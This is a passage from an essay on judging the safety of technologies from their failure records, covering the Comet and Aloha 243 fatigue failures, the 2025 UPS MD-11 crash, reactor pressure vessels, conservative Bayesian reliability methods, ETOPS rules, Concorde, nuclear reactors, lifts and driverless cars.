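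Much of that larger gap came from the order of the company's tests. Before testing the section for fatigue, de Havilland had checked its strength at pressures far above those of normal flight. The overload permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the openings. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal held the stretched areas in compression. Every later cycle had to overcome that compression before it could pull a crack open, so cracks grew more slowly. The airlines' Comets had never been through such a heavy overload, so the section's fatigue life was a poor guide to theirs.

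Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954* places the origin of the Elba failure in the cabin roof, at an opening for a navigation aerial with an opaque fibreglass panel. The popular story blames square windows, though the Comet's windows had rounded corners. The story has some basis, because the Comet in the tank did fail near a window. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) examines such cracks in another Comet cabin. Stress concentrates at the corner of any opening, whether it is for a window or an aerial. Aviation Safety Network also points to de Havilland's method of punching rivet holes, which could leave flaws for cracks to start from.

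The Comets failed under ordinary loads repeated on every flight. The cabin was comfortably stronger than the official requirement, but that margin protected against a single very heavy load.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

By 1988 engineers understood fatigue much better, and Boeing had designed the 737 to survive it. On 28 April that year, an Aloha Airlines 737 was at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an eighteen-foot strip of the fuselage tore away, leaving passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. The pilots landed the aircraft, and the only person killed was a flight attendant.

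*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) gives two reasons why this was not supposed to happen. Boeing had divided the skin into panels ten inches square and bordered them with "tear straps", which were meant to divert a crack so that one panel would flap open and release the pressure gently. The design allowed for a crack as long as 40 inches. Engineers also believed that no crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections.

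That belief was reasonable for a single crack. But the glue between the layers of skin had failed in places, salt water had got in, and corrosion had forced the layers apart. This put extra stress on the rivets, and small cracks formed at many neighbouring holes. In a row of forty rivets an inch apart, a crack at one hole would have to grow 40 inches to reach the design limit, but if all forty holes crack, each crack needs to grow only half an inch in either direction to meet the next. The small cracks joined into one that ran straight past the tear straps. Boeing had designed its safeguards on the assumption that cracks would come one at a time, but corrosion and age were a common cause of cracks at many holes.

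The NTSB criticised Aloha's maintenance, but the airline said it had complied with every relevant FAA rule. Downer calls the crash an "epistemic accident", one caused by an engineering belief that was well founded but wrong. He thinks such accidents are unavoidable because no amount of testing can show that a theory covers every case. This is slightly too strong for Aloha, where a more thorough inspection might well have found the cracks. A passenger said afterwards that she had noticed one as she boarded. But he is right that an airline could have followed the maintenance schedule and still been in danger, because the schedule assumed the wrong pattern of crack growth.

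US regulators have since changed their rules to reflect this doubt. Makers of large airliners must now declare a "limit of validity", the number of flights or hours up to which their evidence supports the maintenance programme. Airlines may not fly an aircraft past that limit, however well the aircraft has performed.

### UPS flight 2976

On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo plane lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed just beyond the airport. Three pilots and twelve people on the ground died. Fatigue was again the mechanism, but parts of the same kind had been failing for 23 years, and engineers who studied the failures had judged them harmless.

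Each wing engine of an MD-11 hangs from a pylon. At the rear, the pylon joins the wing through two side-by-side metal eyes, or lugs, which hold a single bearing made of a ball inside a steel ring, the race. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* says that fatigue cracks started around the ring's whole circumference, at the edge of a groove on its inner surface, and made up about 75% of the fracture. Investigators also found fatigue cracks in both lugs.

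Aviation Week & Space Technology's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reconstructs the ten earlier failures, the first of them in 2002, from an NTSB hearing. Operators reported seven to Boeing, which had bought the MD-11's original maker, and four to the FAA. Only two were reported to both, and one was reported to neither. In September 2007 a mechanic found a cracked lug as well as a broken ring on an aircraft with just 6,058 cycles. Boeing concluded this was "not a safety issue". By its analysis, a crack in a lug would hardly grow, and if one lug did break, the other would hold the engine.

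Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and recommended the new version, but did not forbid the old one. Its letters to airlines in 2008 and 2011 did not mention damage to the lugs. According to the NTSB, Boeing told airlines in the second letter that a bearing failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". UPS read both letters and decided it didn't need to do anything more.

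The precursor formula from aviation's near misses shows how much depended on Boeing's analysis. By themselves, ten bearing failures without a lost engine show only that fewer than about 26% of such failures cause the loss of an engine. The rest of the confidence came from believing that the second lug would hold. But the lugs were not independent safeguards against a broken bearing ring, because they held the same bearing and the ring could damage both.

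The same confidence delayed inspections. Mechanics were to examine the lugs with advanced equipment for the first time at 19,900 cycles. In 2014 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to raise this threshold to 29,260, based on a calculated fatigue life. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* notes that by then at least five bearings had failed at between 6,058 and 13,650 cycles. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043, so under the old threshold the examination would have been due about 1,100 flights before the crash.

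Meanwhile the aircraft showed no sign of trouble. UPS had last inspected the mount visually in October 2021, and mechanics lubricated the bearing 17 days before the crash. A pilot who flew the aircraft that morning told investigators that "everything just worked" (Z93 Country, 2026). When UPS examined its 26 MD-11s after the crash, it found broken rings on three of them, all of which had been adding successful flights to the type's record.

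FAA officials testified that four reports spread over several years would not have shown a trend, according to Carrier Management (2026). That is statistically fair, since Boeing alone sends the FAA about 4,000 such reports a year, about half of them concerning potential safety issues. But the cracked lug mattered even without a trend, because it contradicted the analysis. An FAA adviser said at the hearing that the crack was never included in the formal review. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the former investigator Jeff Guzzetti noted that the original manufacturer had called this kind of bearing failure a "safety of flight condition" in 1980.

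*UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and the FAA have acknowledged misunderstanding the risk, and that the NTSB might not publish its final report until early 2027. UPS has retired its MD-11s. FedEx is flying its MD-11s again, on condition that it replaces the bearings every 4,000 cycles, well below the cycle count at the earliest known failure.

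### Pressure vessels

Knowing how a technology fails can also support a claim that its record alone could not. Pressure vessels are the best example, especially the thick steel ones that hold nuclear reactor cores. None has burst in a commercial light-water reactor, the most common kind, in well over 10,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, 10,000 years without a rupture imply a rate below one in 3,300 a year. Safety cases for these vessels typically require a rate of one in a million a year or lower, and showing that from a clean record alone would take a record 300 times as long.

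Fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracked materials break, fills much of the gap. A crack bursts a vessel when it reaches a critical length:

*critical length = (1/π) × (toughness ÷ (Y × stress))²*

*Y* is a number that depends on the shape of the crack and the vessel. Because stress is squared in the formula, one test at high pressure can rule out much smaller cracks than normal operation can. If a new vessel holds at 1.5 times its working pressure, any crack in it must be shorter than 1/1.5², or 44%, of the length that would burst it in normal use. Years of normal operation could never show this, because a vessel with a crack at 99% of that length runs just like a sound one.

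Engineers then calculate how quickly the largest remaining crack could grow, and inspectors use ultrasound to look for cracks before one could become dangerous. Neutrons from the core slowly make the steel brittle, which reduces the length at which a crack becomes dangerous. Operators therefore place samples of the same steel closer to the core, where they age faster than the reactor vessel, and remove some from time to time for testing. The tests give early evidence about wear that the vessel has not yet reached.

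Engineers can support a claimed failure rate of about one in a million by combining steps that are each easy to test. Suppose that one vessel in 100 leaves the factory with a serious crack, that inspectors miss one serious crack in 100, and that one missed crack in 100 grows long enough to burst the vessel. One vessel in a million would then burst. About 300 trials without a miss are enough to show that inspectors miss fewer than one crack in 100, and the trials can use steel blocks with planted cracks. Multiplying the three rates is valid only if the steps are independent or if each rate already allows for the others. A batch of bad steel, for example, might make cracks more common, harder to find and quicker to grow.

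The theory also covers only the ways of failing that someone thought to include. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the pressure. The calculations of crack growth had not covered this kind of corrosion. The vessel did not burst, so Davis-Besse still counts towards the clean record.

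### Doubt about the argument

The MD-11 and Davis-Besse suggest that an assessor should allow for the chance that a safety argument is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple formula for this:

*risk on the next demand ≤ p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H*

q_L is the claimed failure rate, p_L is the assessor's confidence that the claim is true, and q_H is the worst credible rate if the claim is false. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a new aircraft's chance of disaster is at most one in a billion per flight. If that is wrong, the worst credible chance is one in 1,000. The first term is then about one in a billion. The second is 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times larger and makes up almost all of the risk.

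Strengthening the claim would therefore not lower the bound. If the engineers calculated a rate of one disaster in a trillion flights, with the same 99% confidence, the bound would still be one in 100,000. Reducing the doubt from 1% to 0.1% would make it ten times lower, as would a second safeguard that kept the worst case to one in 10,000. Early in a system's life, the assessor's effort is better spent on finding mistakes in the argument and limiting their consequences than on making the claimed figure smaller. How much confidence is reasonable depends on how well engineers understand the ways the system can fail, which is very well for steel and hardly at all for general-purpose AI models.

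British nuclear regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s when licensing the Sizewell B power station. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the software meant to shut down the reactor had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. They went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler system without software provided a second means of protection. Extensive testing after licensing supported the weaker figure with high confidence. The experts never said exactly how confident they were in either number, which led Bishop and colleagues to look for a way to calculate with such doubts.

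### How clean demands reduce the doubt

Their method was an early form of conservative Bayesian inference. It requires just one judgement from the assessor, for example 80% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

The most pessimistic beliefs that fit this judgement put the 80% on a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000, the worst that the claim allows, and the other 20% on a single higher rate. Before any operation, the worst higher rate is certain failure, which makes the risk on the first demand about one in five. A single success rules that rate out. After *n* demands without a failure, a system with a very high failure rate would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a rate barely above the claim would add little risk. The worst higher rate is now between these, at roughly one failure in *n* demands, because a system with that rate still has about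 a 37% chance of no failures. The assessor updates the two probabilities by Bayes' rule and uses them to average the two failure rates.

| Clean demands | Highest risk on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 125 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 92,000 |

It takes about 1,000 demands without a failure for the assessor to believe in a risk of one in 10,000, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini found for the same example. Laplace's formula, which uses only the record, would give a risk of one in 1,002. Adding the prior argument therefore lowers the estimated risk about tenfold, even though the assessor gave that argument a 20% chance of being wrong.

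As long as *n* is small compared with the number of demands in the claim, a simple approximation gives nearly the same answers:

*highest risk on the next demand ≈ claimed rate + 0.37 × (doubt ÷ confidence) ÷ n*

Doubt divided by confidence is a quarter at 80% confidence and about a hundredth at 99%. At 99%, the assessor could believe in a risk of one in 10,000 after some 40 demands without a failure, instead of the 1,000 needed at 80%. An argument that removes doubt before the system enters service therefore greatly reduces the amount of operation needed afterwards. Starting with a few copies of the system limits the harm while the doubt is still large.

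The risk in the table never falls below one in 100,000, however long the record, because the assessor never expressed any belief in a lower rate. Bishop and colleagues remove this floor by letting the assessor give some probability, however small, to the system having no faults.

The method's result is also conservative only for the claim it was derived for. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise that the most pessimistic beliefs about the next demand differ from the most pessimistic beliefs about surviving the next thousand. An assessor who multiplied up the one-demand figure to cover a thousand demands could get an answer that is not conservative.

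Wear causes a more basic problem, because the method assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every demand. Suppose an assessor had begun with 80% confidence that the Comet that crashed near Naples would fail at most once in 100,000 flights. After its 900 or so flights without failure, the formula would have put the risk of failure on the next flight below one in 9,600. The estimated risk would have fallen with every flight while the cracks were growing. Before using a clean record in this way, an assessor has to know whether the system wears out, and for the Comet, investigators learned this from the water-tank test.

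## Why airliners meet the conditions and other technologies often do not

No test before service can show that an airliner's critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, yet people trust new airliners from the first day, and experience has mostly proved them right. Downer (2017) tries to explain why in *The Aviation Paradox*. He concludes that airliners are a special case and that their success is a poor reason to trust the same kind of reliability calculation for a nuclear reactor.

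### Downer's argument

Downer writes that people usually learn how reliable a machine is from its past failures. An army, for example, counts how often its rifles have jammed and assumes that they will keep jamming at that rate. Nobody would accept learning how reliable a new airliner or reactor is by counting its failures in service, so regulators have to predict its reliability before it enters service.

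Butler and Finelli's calculations showed that tests alone cannot support the prediction. Engineers therefore test the parts separately and combine the results, assuming that backups fail independently of the parts they back up.

A test never matches real use exactly, and nobody can list all the differences that might matter. Downer calls this the problem of relevance. In one of his examples, engineers test a running jet engine by firing dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but they still argue about which species to use, how many to fire and at what speed. The models that combine test results have the same weakness. A model may treat engine failures as independent, but birds fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely.

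Such mismatches matter a great deal for a machine that must almost never fail, though hardly at all for most others. By the formula for doubt about a safety argument, a 1% chance of having missed a fault that causes a failure every 100,000 hours adds one failure per 10 million hours to the expected failure rate. That is a thousandth of the rate allowed by a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, but a hundred times the rate allowed by a target of one in a billion. Downer calls this difficulty a "march of nines" in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. For each extra nine in a requirement such as 99.99%, engineers must foresee circumstances ten times rarer than before.

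Downer says that service records have confirmed the regulators' predictions for nearly every modern type of airliner, although the argument above seems to imply that nobody could build one this reliable, or know that they had. That is fair, but a record tests the aircraft as a whole much better than it tests any one system. Suppose an airliner has a hundred critical systems, each allowed one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The whole aircraft is then allowed one in 10 million hours. Checking that figure takes 30 million fleet hours without such a failure, while checking a single system takes three billion.

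Downer resolves the paradox by arguing that regulators rely in practice on the performance of earlier airliners rather than on tests and models. The FAA, he says, satisfies itself that the design changes will do no harm, then assumes that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. This works because manufacturers change their designs slowly. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised large savings in weight and fuel, but manufacturers adopted them only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

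The remaining condition is learning from failures, which Downer, following the historian Edward Constant, calls recursive practice. Investigators find out why an aircraft crashed or nearly crashed, and engineers correct the detail responsible. The lessons are often so specific that they would be useless on a very different aircraft, so keeping the design stable also keeps them useful.

Predicting an aircraft's reliability takes less knowledge than improving it. If an aircraft type has had one fatal crash per million flights for thirty years, a regulator can predict roughly the same rate for a close copy, even if nobody knows why any of the aircraft crashed. To reduce the rate to one in 10 million, engineers must find the causes and remove them. Each correction makes the new aircraft a little less like the old one, so the old record becomes less useful for predicting its reliability. Aviation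 can both predict and improve reliability because most corrections are small, although the 737 MAX showed that a small change can be disastrous.

The argument is weakest where it relies on new aircraft being "similar" to old ones. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but Downer concedes that they can never define a light modification perfectly. They depend on manufacturers to judge it honestly. He therefore saw a warning when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, apparently because someone had left out its bolts. Nobody died, and the failure did not involve a subtle gap in engineering knowledge. Downer cautions against drawing large conclusions from one event, but he thought it fitted other signs that Boeing's culture had declined. If he is right, part of the old record no longer applies to new aircraft,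 even those with identical designs, because the company building them has changed.

### Twin-engine flights over oceans

The rules for flying twin-engine airliners far from land show how a regulator can grant permission based on a service record. If one engine stops over an ocean, the aircraft must reach an airport using the other engine. According to FAA (2003), in 1985 airlines began flying certain twins more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport under a programme called ETOPS, now short for extended operations.

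FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets out what a manufacturer must show. Under the standard method, the world fleet of a particular aircraft and engine combination must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours, though the FAA may accept fewer if there is other relevant experience. The fleet's rate of engine shutdowns in flight, averaged over the last twelve months, must also be low enough for the diversion time that the manufacturer wants:

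| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate | Expected shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate | Chance that the other engine stops during the diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 engine-hours | 12.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 engine-hours | 5 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Over 180 minutes | 1 in 100,000 engine-hours | 2.5 | 1 in 20,000, for five hours |

The last column is the shutdown rate multiplied by the length of the diversion. The limits on the rate are tighter for longer diversions because the second engine has more time to fail. A manufacturer that only just qualifies for 120 minutes must also list corrections that would bring the rate down to 1 in 50,000.

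These rates are high enough to measure. Twenty-five twin-engine aircraft, each flying 5,000 hours a year, would accumulate the 250,000 engine-hours in one year. The record can include some shutdowns, and it is more informative when it does.

An assessor can use the shutdown rate to estimate the much smaller risk that both engines stop on the same flight. On a ten-hour flight, a twin-engine aircraft with a shutdown rate at the 180-minute limit has a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing an engine. Even if every loss led to a three-hour diversion, both engines would stop on only about one flight in 42 million.

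That figure applies only if the engines fail independently. In the 1980s a three-engine Lockheed L-1011 lost oil pressure in all its engines after leaving Miami, because mechanics had fitted oil plugs without their sealing rings. FAA maintenance rules for ETOPS flights now restrict work on both engines during the same visit. The design rules also require at least three independent sources of electrical power.

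The shutdown limits are weaker than they look, because they apply to the observed rate, not to an upper bound on the true rate. A fleet that accumulates 250,000 engine-hours in a year with a true shutdown rate twice the 180-minute limit would average ten shutdowns. It would still have about a 7% chance of five or fewer, which would meet the limit. For approval beyond 180 minutes, the corresponding chance is about 12%.

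The FAA therefore asks for more than the rate, and its rules make Downer's recursive practice a legal requirement. The manufacturer must list every shutdown and every case in which an engine kept running but did not give the thrust the crew wanted. It must generally find the cause of each and show that its correction works, although the FAA waives this if the fleet's rate is already low enough. After approval, the fleet has to stay within FAA limits on the same twelve-month average.

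A new aircraft has no service record, so its manufacturer can seek approval by a second route, called Early ETOPS. The manufacturer must show how it has prevented the relevant problems of its earlier aircraft from recurring. FAA's *AC 33.201-1* applies the same requirement to engine makers, who must design out the failures known from their other engines. The aircraft manufacturer also runs a complete propulsion system on a test stand, then takes it apart to look for damage. It flies at least one aircraft on simulated ETOPS flights, including diversions of the maximum length on one engine. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with 180-minute ETOPS approval.

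A combined route replaces some of the test flying with 15,000 engine-hours of service. By the rule of three, 15,000 hours without a shutdown show only that the rate is below 1 per 5,000 hours, which is ten times the 180-minute limit. That much service can expose a badly flawed engine, but it is too little to show that an engine meets the requirement. Most of the confidence comes from the earlier aircraft and from the tests. Downer's account explains the reliance on earlier aircraft well, but it probably understates the value of the tests, which the FAA treats as real evidence when they are designed to find failures that engineers already understand.

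### Concorde

Concorde differed more from the usual airliner design than any other type that stayed in service. It cruised at more than twice the speed of an ordinary jet, which required a different wing, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and had one fatal accident, on 25 July 2000, when an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal while taking off from Paris. A tyre burst, fuel poured from a wing tank and caught fire, and the aircraft crashed, killing 109 people on board and four on the ground.

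Concorde's record of one fatal crash in 27 years is less good than it sounds, because only 14 Concordes entered service and they flew much less than other jets. Downer puts the total at about 50,000 flights, but this seems to be the figure for British Airways alone, since the airline's *Celebrating Concorde* gives just under 50,000 for its own fleet. Boeing counted one Concorde loss by the end of 2000 and a rate of 12.05 losses per million departures, which implies 83,000 flights. Boeing's summary for 2003 gives a rate of 11.36, which implies 88,000 flights by the time Concorde retired.

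Downer's figure of 232 million Boeing 737 flights over the same period also looks wrong. According to Boeing, all Western-built jets made 429.9 million departures between 1959 and 2003. The loss counts and rates in Boeing's latest summary imply about 136 million departures for the two older generations of 737, including flights up to 2025. His main point still holds after correcting both figures, because the 737 flew roughly a thousand times as often as Concorde.

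Before its crash in 2000, Concorde had made about 83,000 flights without a fatal accident. For that record, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1 in 28,000 flights on the fatal accident rate. The average for Western-built jets from 1994 to 2003 was about one fatal accident in 1.6 million departures. An aircraft ten times as dangerous as that would still have had a 60% chance of matching Concorde's record. Concorde's 24 years without a death were therefore almost no evidence that it was as safe as an ordinary airliner.

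The crash brought Concorde's lifetime rate to one fatal accident in 88,000 flights, about 18 times the average for other jets. Downer concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners, and that regulators should have refused to approve it. One crash cannot prove that Concorde was less reliable, because a type as safe as the average would have had about a 5% chance of at least one fatal accident in that many flights. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, somewhat strengthens Downer's case, since it crashed twice and made only 55 passenger flights.

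Records from before the crash already contained better evidence about Concorde's reliability. BEA's *Concorde Accident Report* lists 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, about one for every 1,500 flights. Twelve of these damaged the wings or fuel tanks, and in six of those twelve something penetrated a tank. In June 1979, for example, a tyre failed as a Concorde took off from Washington, a second tyre burst, and debris made small holes in three tanks.

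None of the 57 events had ruptured a tank or started a fire. But six punctures without a disaster show only that fewer than about 39% of punctures lead to one. If the true share was one in six, Concorde would be expected to crash about once in 83,000 flights. The operators responded to the tyre failures by strengthening the wheels and tyres in 1982, and both airlines eventually stopped using retreaded tyres. But they had not flown enough to learn how bad a burst tyre could be, and no similar aircraft had flown enough to provide that evidence.

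### Nuclear reactors

Downer mainly disputes the claim that regulators can know a reactor's safety as well as they know an airliner's. About 400 power reactors were operating in 2011, far too few to test a requirement like the one for airliners. Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. Some use pressurised water and others boiling water or gas, each kind has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to the local risk of earthquakes and floods. Experience at one plant may therefore be a poor guide to another.

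Commercial reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents with core damage, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident per about 6,700 reactor-years. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting damaged reactors instead of accidents gives five, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Including early and experimental plants would raise the rate.

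This record can test some claims. US regulators have long used a benchmark of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, with a 32% chance of three or more, so the record is consistent with the benchmark. If the three Fukushima reactors count as separate failures, the chance of five or more is only 5%. They should not count separately, since one tsunami disabled them all. But this shared failure also means the plant's reactors and backups were much less independent than assumed in its safety case. A rate of one in 100,000 is much harder to defend, because the chance of three or more accidents would be only about 0.1%.

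So Downer goes slightly too far when he says that reactors are too few for their record to test what experts claim. The record is strong evidence against an optimistic figure for reactors as a whole, although it cannot confirm such a figure for a particular design. Designers of new reactors often claim less than one core-damage accident in a million reactor-years. Demonstrating that would take three million reactor-years without such an accident, which 400 reactors would need 7,500 years to accumulate.

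In nuclear power, the closest equivalent to an airliner fleet is France's group of 34 reactors built to much the same 900-megawatt design. They have run for roughly 1,400 reactor-years without a core-damage accident, which puts the accident rate below about one per 470 reactor-years. The shared design makes each reactor's record more relevant to the others, but the group still has too little operating experience for its record to be good evidence of reliability.

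After Chernobyl and Fukushima, many nuclear experts said the accidents had little relevance to other designs. Downer replies that if accidents at other plants are irrelevant, so are those plants' years without accidents. An expert can answer this objection only by explaining which features caused the accident and showing that the other design lacks them.

Regulators have a better reply, which is that they estimate risk from the failure rates of components rather than by counting meltdowns. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure these rates, and probabilistic risk assessment combines them into an estimate for the whole plant. The case for pressure vessels uses the same approach and has the same weaknesses. At Fukushima, analysts had misjudged both the tsunami and the independence of the backup generators.

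The industry also argues that the historical rate overstates today's risk, because operators have improved their plants after each accident. That is plausible, but the record since Fukushima is still too short to confirm it. Reactors have since run for about 6,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident, which supports an upper bound of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years. Even if the earlier rate had not changed, there would have been a good chance of seeing no accidents in that time.

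Downer wants governments to act as though the probability of a meltdown were unknown and probably higher than the official estimate. They would again examine the consequences of large accidents, as US officials did until a 1975 study persuaded them that such accidents were too unlikely to matter. They would also plan evacuations for large leaks as well as small ones, and reconsider putting several reactors on one site. These proposals are sensible even for someone more confident in reactor safety than Downer, because they limit the harm if the safety argument is wrong.

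### How stable are airliners?

The Boeing 787 is a difficult case for Downer's argument because composites make up much of its structure, including the fuselage. In a 2016 study of its development, Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. If those engineers were right, manufacturers sometimes make big changes, and the evidence for the 787's safety cannot come entirely from the record of metal aircraft.

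Downer replies that engineers calling a change radical does not settle how new it is. Military aircraft had used composites for decades, and he thinks the engineers found the change so dramatic because the industry is so conservative. His point about military experience is good, though fighters and airliners differ in their loads, lifetimes and maintenance. The rest of his reply makes the theory too easy to defend, because if engineers' caution about a change counts as proof of stability, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

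The 787's history gives both sides some support. Its composite structure has flown more than 30 million hours, and no crash has been traced to it, but even the oldest aircraft are only about fifteen years old, so their record is little evidence of how the material behaves at thirty. By contrast, the lithium-ion batteries failed early. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two failed in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If the calculation had been right, the chance of two or more such failures by then would have been about one in 20,000. Regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had redesigned the installation. The batteries are a better example of Downer's argument than the composites, because Boeing's badly wrong prediction came from tests and analysis of a part with little service history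 in airliners.

### Reliable organisations and safe designs

Other research explains good records by how organisations work. In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of "high reliability organisations" studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that seemed to have remarkably few accidents. They credited habits such as learning from near misses, letting junior staff stop an operation, and having people check one another's work.

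Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object first to how researchers of high reliability organisations chose their cases. By one definition, an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any surviving organisation meets this definition, because one can imagine a disaster at every second of its operation. A fair comparison uses accident rates per unit of the same activity, and by that measure landing on an aircraft carrier is fairly dangerous.

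They also argue that the organisations had easier problems than they seemed to, because their technology was well understood and had barely changed for decades. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it does harm, though the helicopter route near Reagan airport was a deadly exception. By contrast, over 3,000 of the Space Shuttle's more than 4,000 most critical components had waivers that let it fly with potential problems unresolved. NASA's engineers could not have learned how the shuttle's insulating foam behaved by adopting the habits of an aircraft carrier's crew.

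This criticism is consistent with Downer's view of the value of stable, familiar technology, but unlike him it separates reliability from safety. Dulac and colleagues explain that the Mars Polar Lander was lost although none of its parts had failed. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, the software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and the engines shut down too early. A long record of reliable legs and software would not have revealed this danger, because it came from combining them.

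Dulac and colleagues are also more hopeful than Downer about technologies without a long record. Designers can often remove a hazard or limit its effects without predicting everything that might go wrong. A shipbuilder does not need to list all the ways a ship can sink before fitting lifeboats. So it may be possible to make a technology safe even if nobody can prove that it will almost never fail. This argument applies less to airliners, which have no equivalent of a lifeboat. For reactors, it depends on how well the containment and the evacuation plan would work in an accident.

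### Lifts

A lift's trips are not independent evidence of its reliability, because they all depend on the same ropes and maintenance. Suppose that a city has 10,000 lifts, each making 200 trips a day, and no car falls in a year. If the 730 million trips were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one fall in 243 million trips. Counting each lift once instead gives 10,000 lift-years and a bound of one fall in about 3,300 lift-years.

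Most of the confidence in lifts comes from how they work. A lift car usually hangs from several steel ropes, any one of which can normally hold it. If the car descends too fast, a governor triggers brakes that grip the guide rails. Inspectors can see rope wear long before a rope breaks. They can also test the brakes, which might otherwise never be used and could be broken for years without anyone noticing. When something else goes wrong, the lift can stop, leaving its passengers stuck but safe.

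The weak point for lifts is upkeep. A good record for a city's lifts is little evidence that a particular lift is reliable if its owner has stopped paying for maintenance.

The table compares the four technologies on the conditions that make a clean record good evidence:

| | Enough independent exposure | Stable design and use | Failures noticed | Ways of failing understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
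| Airliners | Yes for the industry and the most common types; no for small fleets or for a single system's one-in-a-billion target | Mostly, though small changes can matter greatly | Crashes always; near misses often, with serious gaps | Well, after decades of investigation, but with occasional surprises |
| Concorde | No, with about 83,000 flights before its crash | Stable in service, but without a close predecessor | Yes; 57 tyre failures were on file | Partly; operators knew that burst tyres could puncture tanks, but not how severe the result could be |
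| Nuclear reactors | Enough to refute some optimistic claims, but not to confirm them | Weak across the industry, better within a standard series | Core damage yes; hidden corrosion sometimes late | Well for single parts, less well for shared causes such as floods |
| Lifts | Yes for ordinary use, though trips in one lift are not independent | The mechanism is stable, but maintenance varies | Falls yes; minor faults may reach only the maintenance company | Very well, and most failures leave the car safely stopped |

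## Self-driving cars as a test case

Driverless taxis have the record most comparable to an airline's of any use of AI. Their miles are easy to count, their crashes are hard to miss, and they can be compared with human drivers on the same streets. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has the best-documented fleet. It has carried the public without a driver since 2020 and is the only US company that publishes its driverless mileage.

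### Miles without a death

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need more than twelve years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet now drives about 4 million miles a week, so it covers the same distance in about sixteen months.

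An assessor who already has good reasons to trust the cars could accept fewer miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same target. Their assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 10% probability that the cars are barely more dangerous than human drivers, because such cars are the hardest to detect.

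The assessor's odds then have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1. Cars a hundred times safer than human drivers would almost certainly complete 69 million miles without a death, while cars slightly worse than human drivers would have a 47% chance of doing so. Dividing the first chance by the second gives 2.1, so 69 million miles are enough. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence would need 476 million miles, more than RAND's figure.

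The assessor needs grounds for the 90% belief. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the design of machine-learning software correct, and suggest basing the belief on a simpler backup system that engineers can check by conventional methods. By their formula, a single death would raise the confident assessor's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the ordinary method would require 435 million after one death. The increase is so large because the assessor's belief allows for cars that are almost perfect, and a death would be so unlikely with such cars that it counts heavily against the belief.

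### Waymo's crash record

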